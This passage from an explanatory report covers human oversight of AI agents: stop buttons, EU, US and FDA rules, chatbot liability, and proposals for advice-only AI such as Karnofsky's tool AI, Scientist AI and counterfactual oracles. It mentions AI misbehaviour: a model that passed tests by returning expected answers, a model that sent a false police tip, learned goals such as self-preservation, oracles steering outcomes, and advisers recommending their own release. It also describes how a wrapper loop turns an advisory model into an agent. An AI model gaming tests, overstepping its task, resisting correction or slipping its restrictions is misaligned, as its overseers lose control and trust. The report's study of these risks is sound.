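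Stopping can also leave a task half finished. Suppose a customer asks an agent to switch her home insurance, and it cancels her old policy before buying a new one. If she presses stop between the two steps, she has no insurance. A developer can avoid this by having the agent buy the new policy first, but somebody has to work out the safe order for each kind of task.

This is a good reason not to rely on a stop button alone, but stopping an agent can still prevent further harm, as it may have when the UK AI Security Institute shut down its test runs.

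Gardhouse and colleagues identify a second weakness, in the duties of deployers (the organisations that use a system). Providers must design systems that people can oversee, but the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out complex oversight measures. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. A regulator could read these duties more strictly, because deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, which can include oversight measures. No court can settle the question until the rules apply.

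Companies that make tools for agents have even fewer duties. They are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate.

Gardhouse and colleagues propose that governments pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces that agents use, and rely more on contract law, tort law (which covers compensation for harm) and financial regulation. Organisations that use agents would need the technical means to monitor and override them. Regulators would need to track how agents behave continuously instead of through occasional reports, and the EU's AI Office could pool the information that different authorities collect. That would take many more specialists than the office has. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff for all its work, including lawyers and economists.

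These proposals are a direction for reform more than a set of rules. They don't specify, for example, which permissions a law should restrict.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, impose duties on large developers instead of classifying systems by use. This avoids having to predict what a general-purpose agent will do, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that it may miss capable agents from smaller companies. A developer's size is also a poor predictor of what its agents will be able to access, such as passwords on a customer's computer.

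### Software that advises doctors

American medical law comes closer to separating advice from action. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a medical device, which means that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a heart monitor. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the other three conditions. The software must be intended to:

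- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support a healthcare professional or give her recommendations;
- let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on it.

The last condition excludes some programs that only advise. A program that recommends an antibiotic could qualify if it shows the test results and guidelines behind its choice, but not if it displays only the drug's name, even though a doctor would still have to prescribe it.

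Developers have found this condition hard to meet. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the disclosures in the FDA's 2022 guidance "virtually impossible to meet". Language models add another difficulty because their stated reasons for a recommendation may not be what led to it. A doctor could check whether those reasons support the treatment, but not whether the model relied on them.

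Software previously had to offer a list of treatments to be exempt from the FDA's device rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA relaxed this requirement in January 2026 and now doesn't intend to enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The new policy is also easier to reverse than a change in the law, because the FDA has only chosen not to enforce a rule.

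On the ten-step scale of automation, this is a move from offering a few options to suggesting one. The sepsis experiment gives some reason to think doctors can handle a single suggestion, since physicians who saw one often improved it. But they were working on written cases, and a doctor with a full waiting room might accept more suggestions unchanged.

Software that issued a prescription itself would not fit the exemption, because it would no longer be supporting a professional's decision. It wouldn't necessarily be illegal. The FDA can authorise software as a medical device, while state law largely determines who may prescribe.

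### When a chatbot's advice costs money

A company can be liable for what its AI system tells people even if the system can't do anything else. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

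Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that they may well follow it.

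Air Canada's customer had to show that he had reasonably relied on its chatbot's answer. If an agent had cancelled his ticket by mistake, he could have lost money without believing anything it said. Many claims about bad advice therefore require proof of reliance, but most claims about harmful actions don't. A company can also argue that the person should have checked the advice. Air Canada argued this because another page on its website stated the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another.

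### When an agent exceeds its instructions

American law has long allowed software to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond without a person's review, which easily covers an AI agent that shops online. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

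That condition matters most when an agent does something its user didn't want. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a drill for no more than $84, and it orders one for $840. She would generally have to pay for a human assistant's purchase if she had authorised it, or if her own conduct had led the shop to reasonably believe that she had. An AI agent isn't a legal agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly.

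On that view, the customer probably has to pay for the drill, because she chose the agent and gave it her card, while the shop received an ordinary order and couldn't see her limit. She would have a better case if the shop should have noticed the mistake, for example because the agent ordered 84 drills for delivery to a small flat. She might also have a claim against the company that sold her the agent, though its terms of service may limit what she can recover.

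The 1999 model law protects some people who make mistakes with software. If a customer types the wrong quantity into a shop's automated system, and the system gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel the order if she acts promptly and returns what she received. This protection covers a person's own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but doesn't clearly help someone whose own agent made the error. The law was written with programs that follow fixed rules in mind, and courts haven't settled how far its principles extend to agents that choose their own steps.

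Contract law doesn't help people who never dealt with the agent or its user. They would usually have to show that somebody was negligent, such as a developer that failed to test the agent or a company that gave it too much access. Criminal law fits even less well. For example, laws against false reports generally require that a person knew the report was false, but nobody at Anthropic knew that the model had sent the Philadelphia police tip.

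### What a signature proves

European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that a company cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign each one as a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA judgment likewise depended on what the bank did with the scores, not on who formally refused the loan.

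Other rules come closer to accepting oversight that exists only in form. The FDA's test concerns what software is intended to let a doctor review, not whether the doctor reviews it. The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, it requires two people to confirm a match separately, which helps only if both examine the match. In Anthropic's study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two people each caught errors at that rate, independently of each other, together they would catch only about 25%.

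A reviewer can sign a loan refusal in seconds without reading the application. Her signature may still let the lender say that a person made the decision, and she may take the blame for a mistake she had no real chance of catching.

Courts can't solve this just by looking at how often reviewers agree with a system. If the system is usually right, a careful reviewer and one who reads nothing will both follow it "in almost all cases", so most of their signed refusals will look the same. A lender could show the difference by recording how long its reviewers take, what information they see, and how many planted errors they reject.

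## Would capable systems be safer if they were only allowed to advise?

Approval prompts and legal duties are meant to control systems that can already act. A stricter proposal is to build the most capable AI systems so that they only answer questions, leaving every action to people.

### Software that shows a plan instead of carrying it out

*Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made an influential early case that capable systems would be safer if they were only allowed to advise. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the institute, which studied how to make future AI agents safe. He asked why it assumed that very capable AI would have to be an agent.

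The relevant passage, which also appears separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change it or ignore it. Karnofsky imagined two programs that both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they already have. The "agent" then carries out that action, while the "tool" displays it along with its likely effects and some good alternatives. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can build either kind of program.

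A system that only advises should be safer because people can examine its plan before anything happens. It also has no reason to mislead anyone, because it isn't instructed to achieve a goal through what it displays. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error. Karnofsky thought a very capable advisory system could even help researchers work out how to build safe agents.

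He also answered some objections. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it, and people can let it collect some kinds itself once tests show this is safe. Someone who releases an agent anyway to gain power would probably ignore research on safe agents too, so the remedy is better security.

The safety of an advice-only system depends heavily on how its plans are presented to people. A route on a map is easy to check, but a plan for reorganising a company might run to thousands of steps, and any summary has to leave most of them out. The summary could also omit the one drawback that people would have cared about.

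### Scientist AI

Karnofsky was writing about software that people designed step by step. Language models learn from human writing, and then from people's ratings of their answers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that learning to imitate and please people can give a model goals nobody chose, such as preserving itself. Taking away the model's tools would not remove those goals.

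Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which explains and predicts without trying to influence events. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another combines the theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system treats "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" as an observation, and "the bridge is safe" as one possible explanation for it, so it doesn't learn to repeat whatever people write. It keeps no memory between questions. More computing power should make it safer by bringing its estimates closer to the single correct probability.

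According to the Scientist AI proposal, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals, and removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control of AI. Scientist AI is designed to have no goals, and its only "action" is to report probabilities. It could still speed up research by suggesting experiments for people to carry out, choosing those most likely to distinguish between competing theories.

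Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea mathematically. Their predictor learns to forecast the consequences of its own answers, but its training never rewards it for those consequences. They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we group predictors before training by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. In a hypothetical case where R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

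The proof is short, so the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many false safety estimates that all fit together, which is unlikely to happen by accident. C should be small because nothing in training points towards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number, and R may be very hard to measure because predictors are almost never accurate before training. The limit also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or any agent built on top of the predictor.

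### No tools, no goals and no influence

"It only advises" can refer to three different restrictions:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No action tools | The system submits a form itself | It persuades someone else to submit the form |
| No goals | It chooses an answer to bring about a result | Its honest answers change what people do |
| No influence | Its answers change anything | Nothing that would make it useful |

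A system can meet one of these restrictions without meeting the others. A chatbot with no tools may still have learned to seek approval. A standing order at a bank moves money every month but has no goals. Google Maps has neither goals nor control of any car, yet it changes traffic across whole cities because so many drivers follow it. It can slow everyone down if each driver's quickest route uses the same street.

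Karnofsky's tool and Scientist AI would both lack goals and tools for taking action, but they would still influence people, because their advice would be meant to be used. Most of today's chatbots fit neither proposal, even without tools, because developers train them partly on whether people like their answers. In the lottery experiment, GPT-5.5 agreed with most of the plans that people described, whereas Google Maps doesn't learn to recommend the route a driver already prefers.

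### Will people put up with an adviser?

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will abandon advisory systems for agents because agents are worth more. Most people who ask for directions, for example, want to get somewhere and would prefer a car that drove them there.

Requiring a person's approval also becomes a greater handicap as the software improves. Suppose a program takes ten seconds to choose a trade and a person takes ten seconds to approve it. Removing the person makes trading twice as fast. If a better program takes one second to choose, removing the person makes trading eleven times as fast.

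People who carry out a system's advice may eventually add mistakes as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

The rapid growth in action tools fits Gwern's prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, adds that companies are building agents deliberately, because customers and investors want them. But this argument is about whether people would keep to the restriction, and it doesn't show that agents are as safe as advisers. A law that applied to every company would remove some of the competitive pressure. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

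### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that an adviser would give worse advice than an agent. Learning involves choices such as which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next, and a system that makes these choices well should learn faster than one that passively receives data. Researchers running a medical trial, for example, can learn more from the same number of patients if they assign more of them to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate.

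This argument also has a logical version. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible adviser. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The claim is also about the best possible systems, which may differ greatly from the ones companies build.

Many of Gwern's examples don't require action tools. When a model selects which part of an image to examine closely, it changes only its own calculation, so an advice-only system could do the same. Experiments do require action, but people can carry them out, as they would for Scientist AI. How much this slows the work depends on the field. A programmer who has to run every test and paste back the error messages loses most of the advantage of fast feedback, while starting a three-month experiment by hand delays a biologist very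 little.

Keeping a capable system free of goals may be harder than denying it tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to solve harder problems. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. This shows that training can teach a model to succeed in ways its developers didn't intend, but it is weaker evidence that the model has lasting goals it would pursue elsewhere. Still, a developer can switch off a model's tools in a minute and has no equally simple way to remove what the model learned in training.

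### When the best advice is to let the system act

The researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that an AI that only advises might recommend its own release. Suppose someone asks a very capable system for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the system itself, which may be faster and more skilled than anyone else who could carry out the plan. For many goals, the best plan would then be to let the system do the work.

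The customer with the double charge could receive such advice today. If she asks for the easiest way to get her $84 back, an honest answer might be "Give me your bank login," even if the adviser has no goals of its own.

The user can refuse a dangerous proposal, and an adviser of the kind Karnofsky described would show her the alternatives. Armstrong worries that the danger may not be obvious. A plan could include software that contains a copy of the system, or it could lead people to consult the system constantly and do whatever it recommends.

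Readers of the post disagreed about how likely this is. One objected that Google Maps doesn't send a driver to Timbuktu when she asks for Tunbridge Wells, and that a system with a limited task would finish it and stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the system's actions but not the contents of its plan. Participants also acknowledged that inventing a simple case in which the best plan is to build an agent is easy, and that showing real systems would behave this way is much harder. The argument seems strongest for large, open-ended goals, where a plan is too complicated for anyone to check and a tireless agent would be most useful.

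### Predictions that make themselves true

An adviser can also change the world through its predictions. If a trusted system predicts that share prices will rise, people buy shares and prices rise. A predicted fall would likewise lead people to sell, and prices would fall. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses this example to show that two opposite predictions can both turn out to be correct. This literature usually calls an AI system that only answers questions an "oracle". An oracle rewarded for accuracy might pick whichever prediction makes the world easier to predict, whether or not it is good for people.

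Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give a numerical example with 26 fictional companies. Investors and customers react to the oracle's published prediction, so each company's profit follows this rule:

profit = 0.7 × profit without a prediction + 0.6 × predicted profit

Suppose a company would have made a profit of 6 if nobody had predicted anything. If the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. If it predicts 10.5, the company makes exactly 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would therefore learn to predict 10.5. Its record would look perfect, even though it had raised the company's profit by 75% without being asked to.

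### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual oracle, which answers as though nobody will ever read what it writes. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody can see yet.
3. The software makes a random draw. With a small probability, say 1 in 100, it hides the answer from everyone permanently.
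4. If it hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.
5. If it doesn't hide the answer, it gives the oracle a reward of zero, shuts it down, and only then shows people the answer.

The oracle's reward is:

reward = H × S

H is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 if people see it. S is a score for accuracy, such as minus the square of the error. With that score, the oracle does best on average by giving the average profit it expects if nobody reads the answer, because only hidden answers count toward its score. For the company above, it would answer 6.

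The oracle can't increase its reward by influencing readers, because the reward depends on the answer only when nobody reads it and is zero otherwise. The random draw that decides whether people will read the answer comes after the oracle has given it, so the oracle has to answer as well as it can every time.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on the 26 companies. Its error on hidden answers fell to zero, but its published answers remained wrong because publishing them changed the profits. People who read a prediction of 6 would see the company make 7.8. Readers learn what would have happened without the prediction, which isn't always what they want to know.

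A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is often what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will prove false, because they intend to prevent the harm. If an oracle warns that a dam will fail and engineers repair it, an ordinary accuracy score would count the warning as a mistake, but a counterfactual oracle would not be penalized for it. The paper also describes a version that hides answers only in the world model it uses for planning, so people could read every real answer.

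### Where the counterfactual oracle fails

The original design works only for questions whose answers a machine can check. To ask whether a new medical treatment works, people would have to be willing to test it even when the software hid the oracle's answer. A question such as "Was this a wise policy?" may never have an outcome that anyone could score. The oracle would also have a reason to tamper with any scoring system it could reach.

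Hiding forecasts works poorly for one-off events. If the software hides a forecast about a coming epidemic, people have to manage without it. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then expect people to read the second one's answer and would take its effects into account. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would refrain from asking again, since they would want an answer to every important question and could easily reword it.

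Training would also be slow. If the software hides 1 answer in 100, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to receive 1,000 scores.

Using several oracles can bring back the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own oracle to predict the price of computer chips. Each oracle makes its prediction as if nobody will read it, but accounts for people reading the other oracle's prediction. Rubi and Johannes argue that the two oracles could converge on a prediction that comes true because people believe it.

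Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This design suits some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't handle. For example, a funder could ask which research project to support, fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. But because people read the answers, the oracle could still make a company's shares rise by picking them.

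Scientist AI deals with self-fulfilling predictions in another way. Users can ask what would happen if its answer had no effect. In the 2026 version, the predictor can also estimate what would happen if people saw a particular answer. When several answers would each come true if people saw them, ordinary software chooses between them using written rules, such as a preference for the least harmful. Someone still has to decide which future is better, but the written rules let others inspect that decision.

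### The case for deciding things yourself

Some reasons to prefer advisers have nothing to do with AI systems escaping control. In "Two models for agentic AI", an essay in the Gulf Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, even when the information comes from a machine. He also expects agents to replace more workers than advisers would.

His most original argument is about bargaining. Most people are willing to compromise to some degree, partly because they care about their reputation and partly because they lack the nerve to hold out. A company could train an agent never to give way, and a supplier with no other customers might have to accept its terms. If both sides had such agents, they could push every dispute to the point of breakdown. An advisory system might recommend the same hard line, but a person could still decide against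 it.

The evidence for these claims is mixed. Students who used a coding agent understood their own programs less well, which supports the point about learning. But in the bargaining game, the model tended to propose trades that benefited both sides more than people's own offers did. Nobody had trained that model to be uncompromising, so the game doesn't rule out Acemoglu's scenario, but it suggests the danger comes from how companies train their agents. A manager could also order employees to follow an adviser's uncompromising advice.

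Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that people should regard AI as a tool under human control, because real agency requires intention and self-reflection. This is a reason to keep people responsible for what AI systems do, but it has less bearing on how dangerous the systems are, since a program can delete a database without intending anything. Margaryan also warns that people can become too dependent on tools, and that risk also applies to systems that only advise.

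### The cost of never acting

A strict ban on action would give up real benefits. Students solved more programming tasks with an agent than with a copilot, and an adviser is little help to someone who can't carry out its advice.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. The safety rule in the 2026 version of Scientist AI compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. The paper assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and says that situations where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. Suppose someone attacks a hospital's computers at three in the morning. A system that can only advise has to wake somebody up and explain the problem, while an agent could disconnect the affected machines at once. The agent might also disconnect the wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how reliable it is and how much harm a delay would cause.

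The 2025 paper on Scientist AI accepts that people may eventually need a safe, superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one. It suggests that a trustworthy adviser could help them find out whether such a safe agent is possible.

A system can be restricted without being limited to giving advice. A self-driving car acts and pursues a goal, but its knowledge is mostly limited to driving, which limits the harm it can do. People could also apply Karnofsky's suggestion for data collection more widely, removing human review one step and one field at a time, after checking that the system handles each step well.

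### A few lines of code

Users can also get around a restriction to advice. A programmer can turn an advice-only model into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it for the next command and runs whatever it answers.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then doing it. Limiting the system to probabilities wouldn't prevent this. A program could list 1,000 possible commands, ask how likely each is to achieve the goal, and run the most promising one. Software could ask the 20,000 questions needed for a twenty-step task, although this would be slower and easier to notice.

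A rule that a model may only advise has to cover the software around it. If people can download the model, its developer can't enforce the rule. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can block automated access or look for long series of requests for the next step. But programmers also ask chatbots for one command after another for ordinary reasons, and an agent with a browser can type into a chat window as a person would.

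Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. Limiting the risk from each answer doesn't automatically limit the total risk. If each of 100 answers raises the odds of some disaster by only 1%, together they multiply the odds by about 2.7 (1.01¹⁰⁰). The 2026 paper acknowledges that checking each answer doesn't guarantee an acceptable total risk, which it treats as a further assumption. The 2025 paper concludes that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

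Supporters of Scientist AI also plan to use it inside agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes separate software that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software update. The predictor then advises by estimating what would happen, but it is part of a system that acts.

A predictor that checks an agent's actions resembles the automated reviewer in Claude Code, except that the predictor's training should leave it without goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues say that such a checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Gwern is right that systems become more intelligent by choosing their own actions, a predictor without goals could end up less capable than the agents it is supposed to stop.
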